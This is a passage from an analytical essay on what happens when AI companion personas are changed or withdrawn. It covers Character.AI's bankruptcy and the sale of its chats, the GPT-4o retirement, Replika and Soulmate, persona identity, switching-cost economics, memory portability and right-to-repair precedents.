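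Character.AI had plenty of engagement. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, cites a filing by the US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies. According to the filing, Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform. By those figures, each user cost about 58 cents a month in computing and brought in about 44 cents. Monthly advertising revenue had grown from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in thirteen months, but revenue from the average chat, including subscriptions, still didn't cover its cost.

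On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a U.S. procedure that lets a business keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (The Character.AI Team, 2026), it told users it would wind the platform down unless it found a buyer who could keep it running. Subscriptions and billing continued in the meantime, and users could export their data.

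"Insolvency" is a slightly loose word here, because Character.AI still had money when it filed. It filed because it saw no way to become profitable. *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had $59.4 million in cash, enough for about seven months at a loss of $8 million a month.

Lawsuits over the suicide and self-harm of teenagers are the obvious alternative explanation. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also claimed the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs, and that making the product cheaper to run had not saved it. Character.AI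 has an interest in blaming the economics of AI rather than harm to children. Still, a company whose computing costs exceed its revenue would lose money even without legal costs.

The legal trouble also made the company hard to sell. Before the filing, its banker approached 28 potential buyers and received one offer, which was unusable, according to *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026). The banker said that litigation and regulation had deterred the others. A struggling app without those problems might have been sold without its users ever facing the threat of closure.

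### The auction and the users' chats

The court process split the company's assets between two bidders. Disney bid $20 million for a perpetual license to some of the company's intellectual property. The license is non-exclusive, so the platform's owner can keep using the same technology. Disney's bid alone would not have kept the characters running.

A second bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered to take over the platform itself. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the company was formed on November 13, a day before Character.AI named it as a bidder, and that the judge insisted on knowing who was behind it. Its backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and its opening offer was $10 million.

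Character.AI announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the previous day's auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, The Character.AI Team, 2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The winning bid equals about six months of the company's revenue, and investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder.

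Nobody had made a usable offer for the platform before the bankruptcy, but now at least two buyers were willing. One likely reason is that a bankruptcy court can let a buyer take assets without the seller's liabilities. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract with Smirks and Pangs required a finding that the buyer was not liable for users' earlier interactions with the characters. This supports the banker's view that legal claims had kept buyers away.

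The same contract required court approval to transfer users' chats without asking the users again. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the sale. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarizes their objections. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. Each chat was linked to a profile, and the data included Character.AI's risk scores for users it had flagged. Under the signed contract, the company's assurances to the buyer about privacy and consent would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period afterwards.

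Character.AI replied in its December announcement that it was selling a working platform, not a store of data. It said users' information would transfer so that they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that no accounts belonging to anyone under 18 would transfer. The court has also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

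This dispute is difficult because the chats are both private disclosures and the shared history that makes a character recognizable to its user. If the court barred the transfer of chats, the characters might survive without any record of the people who had talked to them. The model could also be at risk. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether the company built its models on data it had no right to use. A long pause would protect people's privacy but prolong the losses of a company that has said it will close if it finds no buyer.

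Users have little standing in these decisions. According to *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026), Character.ai planned to inform users through blog posts and links in the app, not by mail. It also arranged to pay up to $2.5 million to cloud and safety suppliers, whose loss could have wiped out the data its characters depended on.

As of December 5, 2026, the court had not approved either sale. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (The Character.AI Team, 2026) listed the hearing for December 3 and 4, but the company now expects it on December 7 and 8 and hopes to complete the sales around the end of the month. The sale was supposed to save the characters, but approval would not secure their future. Unless computing costs have fallen sharply since August, the new owner will have to cut those costs or earn more from each user,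 and switching to a cheaper base model would change the characters.

### Which causes the evidence supports

Running costs are the most convincing common cause of withdrawals. They probably led OpenAI to retire a model with few remaining users, and they nearly led Character.AI to shut down characters with millions of users. Competition adds to the pressure because companies must pay for new models while they still run the old ones.

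Planned obsolescence is the least supported explanation, since neither company was likely to sell its users a replacement. But two cases are a small sample, and both companies relied mainly on subscriptions or advertising, where the theory predicts little planned obsolescence. A fairer test would use lifetime plans and companion devices, where the incentive to end service early is stronger.

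## When an updated persona is no longer the same

When a newer model took over GPT-4o's old conversations, users disagreed about whether they had kept their companions.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan et al., 2026) distinguishes technical continuity, which means that the service still works, from relational continuity, which means that people can still carry on the relationship in the ways that sustained it. Persona continuity concerns the character itself, and is the extent to which a user still recognizes the persona as the same companion after a change. Identity discontinuity is the user's judgment that it is no longer the same companion. Both are matters of degree, and a provider can't determine either by inspecting its servers.

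### What has to persist

The three main candidates for what must persist for an updated persona to remain the same are the base model, the memory and shared history, and the manner of speaking, which includes tone, humor and typical reactions. These usually occur together, but thought experiments can separate them.

| Case | If the base model is what counts | If memory is what counts | If manner is what counts |
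|---|---|---|---|
| A new model with the old memory talks differently | A different companion | The same companion | A different companion |
| The old model loses its memory | The same companion | A different companion | The same companion |
| A new model with the old memory imitates the old manner perfectly | A different companion | The same companion | The same companion |
| Two identical copies run at once | Both are the companion | Both are, until their histories diverge | Both are |

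ChatGPT users experienced something close to the first case in August 2025. One wrote that using the new model was "seriously like meeting a new person", which is evidence that memory alone isn't enough to keep a persona the same. But the model and its manner changed together, so we can't tell from this reaction which change mattered.

If a new base model perfectly imitates the old persona's manner and the provider never mentions the switch, the user has no way to notice it. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) points out that a replacement can affect someone's judgment only if they know or suspect that it happened. Some users who found out a year later might not mind. Others would, like the woman in an example from *How to feel about emotionalized artificial intelligence?* who refuses an identical new robot dinosaur after a child destroys hers. The base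 model probably matters to most users because it produces the persona's manner, and to some it also matters in itself.

A persona that lost its memory would make the same kind of jokes but ask the user's name. We don't usually think that people with amnesia have become someone else, and psychologists have found that people judge identity more by moral character than by memory. Yet the user would have lost the relationship, because only one side would remember it. Ru cites a short experiment in which an agent's memory of earlier interactions affected how competent it seemed but wasn't enough to make people see it as the same agent in a new body. This result may not hold when the user and the persona have a history of several years.

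If a companion has two copies, a user might talk to one on a phone and the other on a laptop. Both start with an equal claim to be the original companion, but within days they have different memories. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued from similar cases involving people that what matters in survival can hold for two successors at once, even though they can't both be identical to the original. This seems plausible for personas too, since a user who lost one copy would still have a companion who remembered nearly everything, but it leaves out the user's wish to be somebody's only partner.

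None of the three candidates is sufficient for everyone. Ru suggests that users weigh the evidence, so that one familiar habit may count for more than a hundred stored facts, and that the weights depend on the relationship. The theory is untested and concerns robots, but it predicts that five small updates could each be acceptable and still add up to a different companion. A provider that compares each version only with the previous one would miss the cumulative change.

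### Replika in February 2023

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, Replika's developer, responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had flirted now answered "let's change the subject".

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from 23 to 141 a day and positive ones from 24 to 60. People were posting four times as much, so the share of negative posts is more informative than the count. That share rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it fell slightly over the same weeks of 2022 and after a later Replika update. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to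 321, and posts with terms related to poor mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classed as sad. The sadness was explicit in 65 of them, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. The software's counts therefore overstate grief somewhat. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

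Subscribers had also lost a feature they were paying for, which could explain much of the anger. To isolate the effect of a changed identity, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Mourning averaged 51 on a 100-point scale if the companion turned cold and 8 if nothing changed. If the company also offered to bring back the old version, the average after a cold update was 39. The same offer raised mourning from 8 to 16 when nothing had changed, perhaps because people suspected a hidden difference.

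Another experiment, with 302 users, tested improvements to the companion. When it became better at understanding language, ratings of identity discontinuity rose from 18 to 46, but mourning rose only from 14 to 21, so people can notice a considerable change without grieving much over it. In another version, the companion gained the ability to talk to more than 8,000 other users at once and be in love with over 600 of them. Discontinuity reached 57 and mourning 40, although people still rated the update as a technical improvement. The user's own conversations needn't have changed, which suggests that exclusivity matters to people in its own right.

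These were reactions to imagined updates, and people may misjudge how they would feel. The later published version of the research, which Ru summarizes, adds the launch of GPT-5. It covers 54,861 posts and seven surveys of 1,452 people, and found that negative posts, talk of loss and wishes for the old version all increased after the real updates.

### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, another companion app, shut down later in 2023 after about a week's notice. For *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), Banks asked 58 Soulmate users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, either metaphorical or literal. Most also saved their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform, and many planned for the closure with their companion.

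According to Syracuse iSchool, where Banks works, a few people were merely disappointed by the loss, and others were deeply distraught. Banks told Scientific American that users understood the chatbot wasn't a real person but considered their feelings about the connection real.

How people coped depended on what they thought the companion was. As *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* summarizes Banks's study, those who saw the persona as portable tried to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who saw it as part of the app grieved for something they couldn't get back.

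### What the #Keep4o posts objected to

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* is a study of 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers sorted the posts by theme. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% expressed dependence on it for work, such as a creative business built around its strengths. Only 6.3% expressed both. More than half of the posts fit none of the study's categories.

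The study then used word lists to examine how people protested. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about rights, consent or a say in decisions (27.7% compared with 14.9%). They were not detectably more likely to express grief or betrayal. Of the 31 posts with the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 made claims about rights.

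The study interprets this as a sign that taking away choice turned private grievances into a collective protest. This is plausible, since people often resist a change more when someone imposes it on them, but the evidence is thin. Rights claims were no more common in the 41 posts with the next strongest language than in posts that hardly mentioned choice. People who complain of force can also be expected to talk about consent, because the two complaints are nearly the same.

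Users who make claims about rights may also be concealing attachment. In *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI Lover Disappeared This Summer"), 姜 (2026) interviewed Chinese users after at least two large platforms removed user-made companions in July 2026. Protesters insisted that they had no emotional dependence and were defending their digital intellectual property. To 姜, they seemed to avoid the word "love". If #Keep4o users did the same, counting themes in their posts would understate how many were attached.

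### Who the samples leave out

The #Keep4o posts came from only 381 accounts, and people write such posts for an audience. Banks recruited participants through an online forum, and the Replika posts came from enthusiast forums. Someone who preferred GPT-5, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to post. The samples therefore can't show what share of users grieved.

They also leave out people who grieved in private. One woman in 姜's report, who runs a hotpot restaurant, had told nobody about her companion. She chose not to move its data because she thought a rebuilt version wouldn't be the same. In the evenings she reread their old chats until she fell asleep.

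Reactions also differ between countries. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese and English posts about the same switch and found a large contrast. Some groups of users quickly expressed loss, while others responded with protest, irony or humor.

Do and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They listed 30 disruptions on 19 platforms and analyzed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments around 19 of those disruptions, with unrelated forums as a control. At an average disruption, the odds that a post showed signs of anxiety rose by 10%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by an estimated 11.5%, but that estimate is also compatible with no effect. Suicidal expression jumped much more after changes that removed something the relationship depended on than after other changes, by a factor of about 1.5 in the odds.

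Those figures describe a community's posts, so they don't show that any individual became ill. Do and colleagues also included most disruptions only if users had visibly objected to them, so their average probably looks worse than the average for all updates.

### Whether a company owes continuity

The argument for a duty to users starts from the company's conduct. Replika advertised a companion "who cares" and was "always here to listen and talk", and it let subscribers make that companion a partner or spouse. If a company invites people to rely on a relationship, profits from their reliance and has sole control over whether the relationship continues, it should take care when it changes or ends it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* draws a similar conclusion for platforms that deliberately cultivate companion-like personas.

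Few people think a television studio owes viewers another season, though it also invites attachment to its characters. A studio differs from a companion company because it never told any viewer that a character cared about them, and viewers can still watch the old episodes. A companion company's duty to its users is stronger the more clearly it invited attachment, so it is stronger for Replika than for a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

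A company that can foresee serious distress has a reason to take care, even without evidence that users are addicted. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of twelve studies that found no proof of true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction, though it accepted that users' bonds with AI can be meaningful.

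Users accept terms of service that allow changes, and legally this may be decisive. The terms make it hard to claim that anyone was promised a permanent persona. According to *AI Mimicking and Interpreting Humans*, the law also places few limits on a companion that is openly artificial and performs as promoted, beyond general protections such as those against undue pressure. But users who agree that a product may change haven't agreed to lose a partner overnight. Few people read the terms, so they do little to correct what advertising leads users to expect. In 20 of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues studied, the company gave no adequate notice, which most terms of service would have allowed.

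Companies can also argue that most users prefer the new version. If so, it should be the default, but that alone doesn't require removing the old one. When only one version can exist, many small gains can outweigh a few large losses. But a company can usually run both for a time, so the decision depends on what that costs and who pays. For a persona with a few hundred users, the cost may well be reason enough to stop running the old version.

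The most serious objection is that ending the bond may be good for the user. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, and the difference in loneliness lasted at least two weeks after they resumed using AI. But 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who lose a companion. Participants also gave up AI assistants altogether, whereas OpenAI moved GPT-4o's users to another chatbot.

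Knox and colleagues count something as a harm if it leaves people worse off than a more responsible design would have. By that standard, an abrupt ending can harm even a user who is better off without the companion, if the company could have handled it better. *"Death" of a Chatbot* calls Character.AI's ban on minors much needed, but reports that some minors experienced it as "absolute hell".

Together, the objections show that companies have no duty to keep every persona forever, but they still have a more modest duty to give notice, offer users a way to keep the shared history and, where the cost is reasonable, allow a period of continued access. There is some evidence that such help matters. In the study by Do and colleagues, loneliness rose more sharply after disruptions where the company offered no practical support.

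### One model for two kinds of user

An upgrade that makes a chatbot more accurate but changes how it sounds helps people who use it as a tool, but can make it worse for people who use it as a companion. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* quotes a user who described GPT-5 as "smarter. But colder."

Suppose a $10-a-month plan has 90,000 subscribers who use it as a tool and get $12 of value a month, and 10,000 who use it for one companion and get $14. An upgrade raises the tool users' value to $15 and lowers the companion users' to $9. The companion users now get less than they pay for, so they cancel, and the company loses $60,000 a month in margin, or $6 for each of them. It will still upgrade if more than 10,000 of the tool users, or one in nine, would otherwise leave for a rival. Even a company that cares about its companion users could make this choice, because they are a minority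 on a shared model.

A company that sells only companions faces less conflict, because nearly all its customers value continuity. General assistants have the most trouble. Separate products for each group wouldn't fully solve the problem, because some people want both from one chatbot.

One response is to let users adjust the new model's manner. By January 2026, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen, ChatGPT users could choose a "Friendly", "Professional", "Candid" or "Quirky" personality. This costs the company little, and Ru predicts that people will accept a change more easily if they helped choose it. But it works only if the company knows what users miss. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint and found that the change was not in empathy. A friendlier setting may therefore adjust the wrong thing. Four presets are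 also unlikely to reproduce the habits that one person's companion developed over a year.

The other response is to keep the old model for people who pay, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o for a time. This preserves the model, the memory and the manner. It can also be profitable. In the example, companion users would pay up to $14 for the old version, $4 more than before the upgrade. The danger is that a company could treat continuity as a premium feature and charge people to avoid a loss that the company itself causes.

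Paying users also keep access to an older model only while enough other people want it. Jane, a user in Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade*, was relieved when OpenAI restored GPT-4o but still had a reasonable fear of future changes.

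## Attachment and memory as costs of leaving

Someone who fears that a provider will change their companion again can switch providers, but switching has costs too. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain in *Coordination and Lock-In* that a person faces a switching cost when they have made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. The investment may be money, time spent learning a product or effort setting up a relationship, and the cost can be psychological.

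People also stay for reasons other than switching costs. A satisfied user would pick the same companion even as a newcomer with no shared history. A habit of chatting every evening makes someone want a companion, but any companion might do. Some people stay because of network effects, which Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, describes as a product becoming more valuable to each user as other people adopt it. Character.AI benefits from these because its users write characters for one another. *The Memory Wars* (2025) treats "memory lock-in" as part of a new kind of network effect, but it is better described as a switching cost, because a companion's memory of one person doesn't benefit other users unless the provider trains on it.

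### What a user loses by leaving

Some of the costs of leaving a companion come from the contract. A user who leaves partway through an annual plan may forfeit the remaining months and any unspent virtual currency. Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, calls costs that companies impose in this way "artificial". The provider could abolish them without changing the companion.

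A user who leaves may also lose what the companion has stored about them, such as their sister's operation or which jokes they are tired of. How much they lose depends on what the old provider lets them export and what the new one can use.

Rebuilding a companion takes effort even when the records survive. The user has to rewrite the character description, correct the new companion's mistakes and repeat old stories. AI can do some of this work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI will remove any lock-in that consists only of the labor of moving, so lasting lock-in will come from context that customers can't export.

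Finally, users may be attached to something they can't rebuild, such as the old base model's manner or the feeling that this particular companion was there during a divorce. This stretches Farrell and Klemperer's definition, because the user can't repeat the investment at any price. In principle, researchers could still measure the attachment as the smallest payment that would persuade the user to leave. Switching costs can be large even for trivial products. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that households behaved as if changing breakfast cereals cost them $3.43, more than a box of any brand.

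### A two-period example

Suppose two identical companies each offer a companion for two periods. Serving a user costs $6 a period, and every user values each period at more than $11. After the first period, switching companies would cost a user $5.

In the second period, the rival is willing to serve the user for $6. Moving would therefore cost the user $11 in total, so the current provider can charge just under $11 and make a profit of about $5. Both companies expect this profit, so they compete for new users by cutting the first-period price to $1. The user pays $12 over the two periods, which is what the service costs to provide.

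Farrell and Klemperer call this pattern "bargains followed by ripoffs". Someone who looked only at the second period would see a price nearly twice the cost and might wrongly conclude that the company was making a large profit overall. In this simple case, whether users foresee the second price makes no difference, because both companies make the same offers.

The result changes when the first price would have to be negative. With a switching cost of $8, the second price would be $14 and the first −$2. But paying people to sign up would attract many who only wanted the money, so the company might make the first period free instead. Users who stayed would then pay a total of $14 for two periods of service that cost $12 to provide. The company could keep the extra $2 or spend it on advertising.

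### Who pays when only some users become attached

Suppose the switching cost is $5 again, but only half of new users become attached, and nobody can tell in advance which ones will. The others can leave at no cost and do so after one period. Each new user now brings an expected later profit of $2.50, so the first price falls only to $3.50.

| | First price | Second price | Total paid by someone who stays | Total paid by someone who leaves after one period |
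|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone becomes attached | $1 | $11 | $12 | – |
| Half become attached | $3.50 | $11 | $14.50 | $3.50 |
| Half become attached, and the company guarantees its price | $6 | $6 | $12 | $6 |

The companies still break even, but attached users now pay $2.50 more than their service costs, and those who leave pay $2.50 less. If lonely people become attached more easily, they will subsidize people who were merely curious.

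This subsidy depends on users not knowing which group they will be in. People who expected to become attached would choose a company that guaranteed a price of $6 in both periods. The $3.50 offer would then attract only people who leave, and the company making it would have to raise its price to $6. But if everyone expects to leave after one period, they all take the $3.50 offer, and the company with the guarantee gets no customers.

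The company that creates the most attachment can also benefit when users don't think ahead. The free companion, with a switching cost of $8, ends up costing $14 in total. A companion with a switching cost of only $2 would cost $4 and then $8, or $12 in total. Users who think ahead would choose the $12 companion, while those who look only at the first price would choose the free one.

People who regret their choice may still be slow to leave. *Procrastination Markets* (2021) predicts that consumers who keep putting off a switch do little to lower the prices they pay.

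### Whether companies come out ahead

In more realistic models, companies usually don't compete away all the profit from switching costs, partly because a company may have to charge everyone the same price. A low price wins new users, while a high one earns more from attached users, so a company with many attached users leans toward the high price. A smaller rival can then more easily win new users without charging very little. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices and profits in general. The single-price model may suit companion apps that advertise one monthly fee to everybody.

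Companies can also try to win each other's subscribers. *Supplier surfing* (Taylor, 2003) models a market in which companies offer people who switch a price below cost and charge a premium to those who stay. With three or more companies, each expects no profit on a new subscriber but earns money on the subscribers it already has. Customers also waste effort moving back and forth between similar services.

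Competition limits the profit from switching costs. Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos study an incumbent that faces a new competitor in every period. If all customers have the same switching cost, the incumbent earns no more over many periods than it would in one. A $5 switching cost is then worth $5 per customer in total rather than $5 every month, because a rival that expects to profit from the customer later will help pay for the move. The result assumes that the switching cost stays the same, but attachment to a companion may grow.

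The theory is also much more developed than the evidence for it. Klemperer says there is little convincing data from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits, although some laboratory evidence suggests that they do.

### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when one party waits until the other has made an investment worth little elsewhere, then demands better terms. A companion provider could do this by waiting until users are attached, then raising the price or moving memory, voice or intimacy to a more expensive tier. Charging for better memory from the start is different, because new users can see the price before they invest anything.

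A promise to freeze the price doesn't necessarily protect the user, because the company can lower quality instead. Suppose a provider has promised to keep its fee at $10 a month. It could save $1 by using a cheaper base model, which would make the companion worth $4 less to an attached user. If leaving would cost the user slightly more than $4, the user stays, losing $4 so that the company can gain $1. Without the promise, the company would have kept the better model and charged $14. The user would lose the same $4, but the company would gain all of it. This is why Farrell and Klemperer warn that an incomplete contract may be worse than none.

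OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o only for subscribers had a similar effect on people who had become attached to it while using it for free. OpenAI retired the model six months later, which is evidence that this effect was not a deliberate strategy.

Other evidence is less direct. Eom and colleagues interviewed a ChatGPT user who resented the change in tone when the safety system took over a conversation. The user said, "I expect to get what I pay for". A paying customer can get a worse service at the same price this way, but the change was probably made for safety. Paradot's upgrade offer on its memory screen isn't clear evidence either, since new users see it before much attachment can have formed.

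To establish deliberate hold-up, researchers would need several years of price and feature records showing that a company gave users a feature, let them come to depend on it and then charged more for it without a matching rise in costs. Interviews and one-off walk-throughs of an app can't provide this.

### What teenagers report

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) report the most direct accounts of attachment leading to spending. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and used a language model to identify those that seemed to be written by people aged 13 to 17. They then sorted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of these posts into themes. One theme, which appeared in 584 posts, was how subscriptions, updates, data practices and technical failures affected users' relationships with companions.

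One user kept renewing a paid plan because, once attached, they couldn't bear the thought of losing access. This was more a switching cost than satisfaction, since the user was paying to avoid a loss. Another user wanted to see how a new companion would develop and considered spending money they didn't really have.

Some users tried to make leaving easier. One copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters. Another used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the platform because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return. A third thought they could recreate their character on another service, but didn't think it would feel like the same companion.

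These accounts can't show how common such experiences are. Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the 584 posts don't represent teenagers in general. They inferred the writers' ages from the text. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those that the model labeled as teen-relevant were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. In naming the theme, they wrote that platform design "converts" attachment into economic dependence. Some users describe such a process, but their accounts can't establish what caused anyone to keep paying.

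### Memory lock-in as a conjecture

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, theorize how memory could make leaving harder. The asymmetry is one side's much greater ability to record, retrieve and combine the history of a relationship. A user who asks a companion to recall past decisions gradually comes to depend on the provider's records, while the provider can manage without the user's memory.

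Dorri and Zwick propose that, where memory is central to a product, a greater asymmetry raises switching costs and helps leading companies hold a larger share of users' interactions over time. They expect the effect to be weaker where people can easily move their histories to another provider. They don't test these hypotheses.

Existing evidence only partly supports the theory. Eom and colleagues found that interviewees who were less attached to a platform were more open to switching, especially if they could keep their conversation history or their companion's specifications. This suggests that memory is an obstacle to leaving for at least some users. But memory made little difference to most outcomes in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

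### What users can take with them

General assistants now let users move some of their history. To attract ChatGPT and Gemini users, Anthropic launched a free tool in March 2026 for importing memories into its assistant Claude, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026). The user pastes a ready-made prompt into the old chatbot, which lists what it has stored about them. They then copy the list into Claude. The prompt also asks for any instructions about tone and style, so the transfer can include part of a character description.

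Google's Gemini assistant accepts a similar list. It can also import full chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude and let the user continue old conversations, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. As of April 2026, the feature was open only to adults and unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

Tools for transferring memory and chat history between chatbots work better for assistants than for companions. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the import as experimental and warns that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work. Users can add such details by hand, but a companion's memory may consist mostly of them. The old chatbot also generates the list of memories to import, so it may leave things out without the user noticing. Google's instructions for moving chat histories cover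 ChatGPT and Claude but don't mention dedicated companion apps.

Even a complete chat history doesn't include the base model, the provider's hidden instructions or the software that selects which memories to bring up. A new companion may therefore have the same facts about the user but raise them at the wrong moments, or in a voice the user doesn't recognize.

Companies have a clear reason to offer import tools, since they want joining to be easy even if they would like leaving to be hard. Farrell and Klemperer describe how Gillette and its rivals tried to make blades that fitted each other's razors, and razors that took only their own blades. Export tools are harder to explain, because *Beyond Provenance* (Chen, Qin and Lin, 2026) presents a model in which no established company offers portability voluntarily, yet Anthropic explains how to export memories from Claude as well as import them.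 Assistant companies may have little choice, because users can easily copy a chatbot's memories if it can list them on request.

### Quality or deeper attachment

Suppose that half of users become attached, and that $3 of the $5 switching cost in the earlier example comes from memory and rebuilding and $2 from attachment to what the user can't rebuild. A good export tool removes the $3, so the second price falls from $11 to $8 and the first price rises from $3.50 to $5. Attached users then pay $13 in total instead of $14.50, while those who leave after one period pay $5 instead of $3.50.

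The tool also strengthens competition on quality. At equal prices, a rival's companion would need to be worth just over $2 more to an attached user to win them over, down from over $5. This gives the current provider more reason to keep improving.

But the export tool doesn't remove the incentive to deepen attachment. Each extra dollar of attachment still lets the provider charge a dollar more. The incentive can even grow if there is a limit to what users will pay. If that limit is $12, a provider charging $11 can gain at most $1 from deeper attachment. Once the tool cuts the price to $8, the provider can gain up to $4.

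This assumes that users are attached to something that stays with the provider. If they mainly love the character and the shared history, they can keep that attachment when they switch providers, so their current provider gains much less by deepening it. Easy transfer should therefore encourage companies to compete on quality for these users, but it may lead them to put more effort into features that are hard to copy, such as a distinctive voice or model.

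Portability could also weaken the incentive to build up a good memory. In Chen and colleagues' model, portability gives more services access to the memory about a person now but leaves less memory in the long run. Each use of the memory exposes that person, which affects their willingness to keep it up to date. The concern is greatest when many buyers reuse the same memory, and seems less serious when one person moves a companion to one new provider. Chen and colleagues still favor portability.

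Making it easier to combine parts from different companies also does not always lower prices. Suppose one company can supply a model for $2 and a voice for $4, while its only rival can supply a model for $4 and a voice for $2. If each sells only a complete companion, competition drives the price down to $6. If users can combine parts, each company can charge almost $4 for the part it makes more cheaply, and users pay nearly $8. Farrell and Klemperer describe this result, but note that it depends on having only two suppliers and that users often do better combining parts when there are more.

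A provider might offer full export voluntarily to reassure new users that it won't exploit them later. Companies have sometimes licensed a competitor to make their product for the same reason. In the two-period example, such a provider would charge $6 in each period. People who expected to become attached would find this attractive, but anyone who compared only first-period prices would still choose a cheaper rival.

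## Repair and what right-to-repair cases show

A user whose companion has changed for the worse can switch to a rival product or try to restore the old companion, which amounts to a repair. Owners of photocopiers, printers and tractors have fought manufacturers over repairs for decades. Most of these disputes concern an aftermarket, the market for parts, repairs or services that a buyer needs after the first purchase.

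### Kodak and the locked-in customer

In the early 1980s, independent companies began servicing Kodak's photocopiers and microfilm machines for much less than Kodak charged. In 1985 and 1986 Kodak stopped selling parts to the independents and to customers who hired them. The companies that made the parts for Kodak also agreed not to sell them to anyone else. Many independents went out of business, and customers who had preferred them had to switch to Kodak's service.

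Eighteen of the independents sued. Kodak asked the courts to reject the case without a trial, arguing that it couldn't overcharge for service because it competed with other brands to sell machines. In *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court refused, six to three. By Kodak's reasoning, cheap independent service should have helped it sell machines, yet Kodak had set out to eliminate that service. Its service prices then rose, and nobody produced evidence that it sold fewer machines.

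The majority thought high information costs and switching costs could explain this. To compare brands properly, buyers would have to estimate breakdowns, repair bills and lost working time over a machine's life, including prices Kodak had not yet set. Some large customers could do so, but Kodak could offer them better terms without lowering its prices for everyone else. In many government offices, one department bought the machines and another paid for service. People who already owned an expensive machine would accept higher service prices before replacing it.

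The Supreme Court's decision only allowed the case to go to trial. A jury later found against Kodak, and an appeals court upheld most of the verdict in 1997. Lower courts have often limited the Supreme Court's ruling to sellers who tighten their policies after customers have bought their products.

### Whether competition for the first sale is enough

The OECD's *Competition Issues in Aftermarkets* (2017), a background note for competition authorities, divides economists into two camps. The Chicago School argues that buyers consider lifetime costs, and that even if they don't, competing companies will cut the price of the machine to win customers they can overcharge later. The post-Chicago School replies that a company usually gains more by exploiting its existing customers than it loses in new sales, even when it has strong competitors.

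According to *When Does Aftermarket Monopolization Soften Foremarket Competition?*, both camps still largely accept that companies in a competitive equipment market can't earn unusually high profits overall. But a company can earn a normal profit overall while charging some customers unfair prices, as the example of attached and unattached companion users showed.

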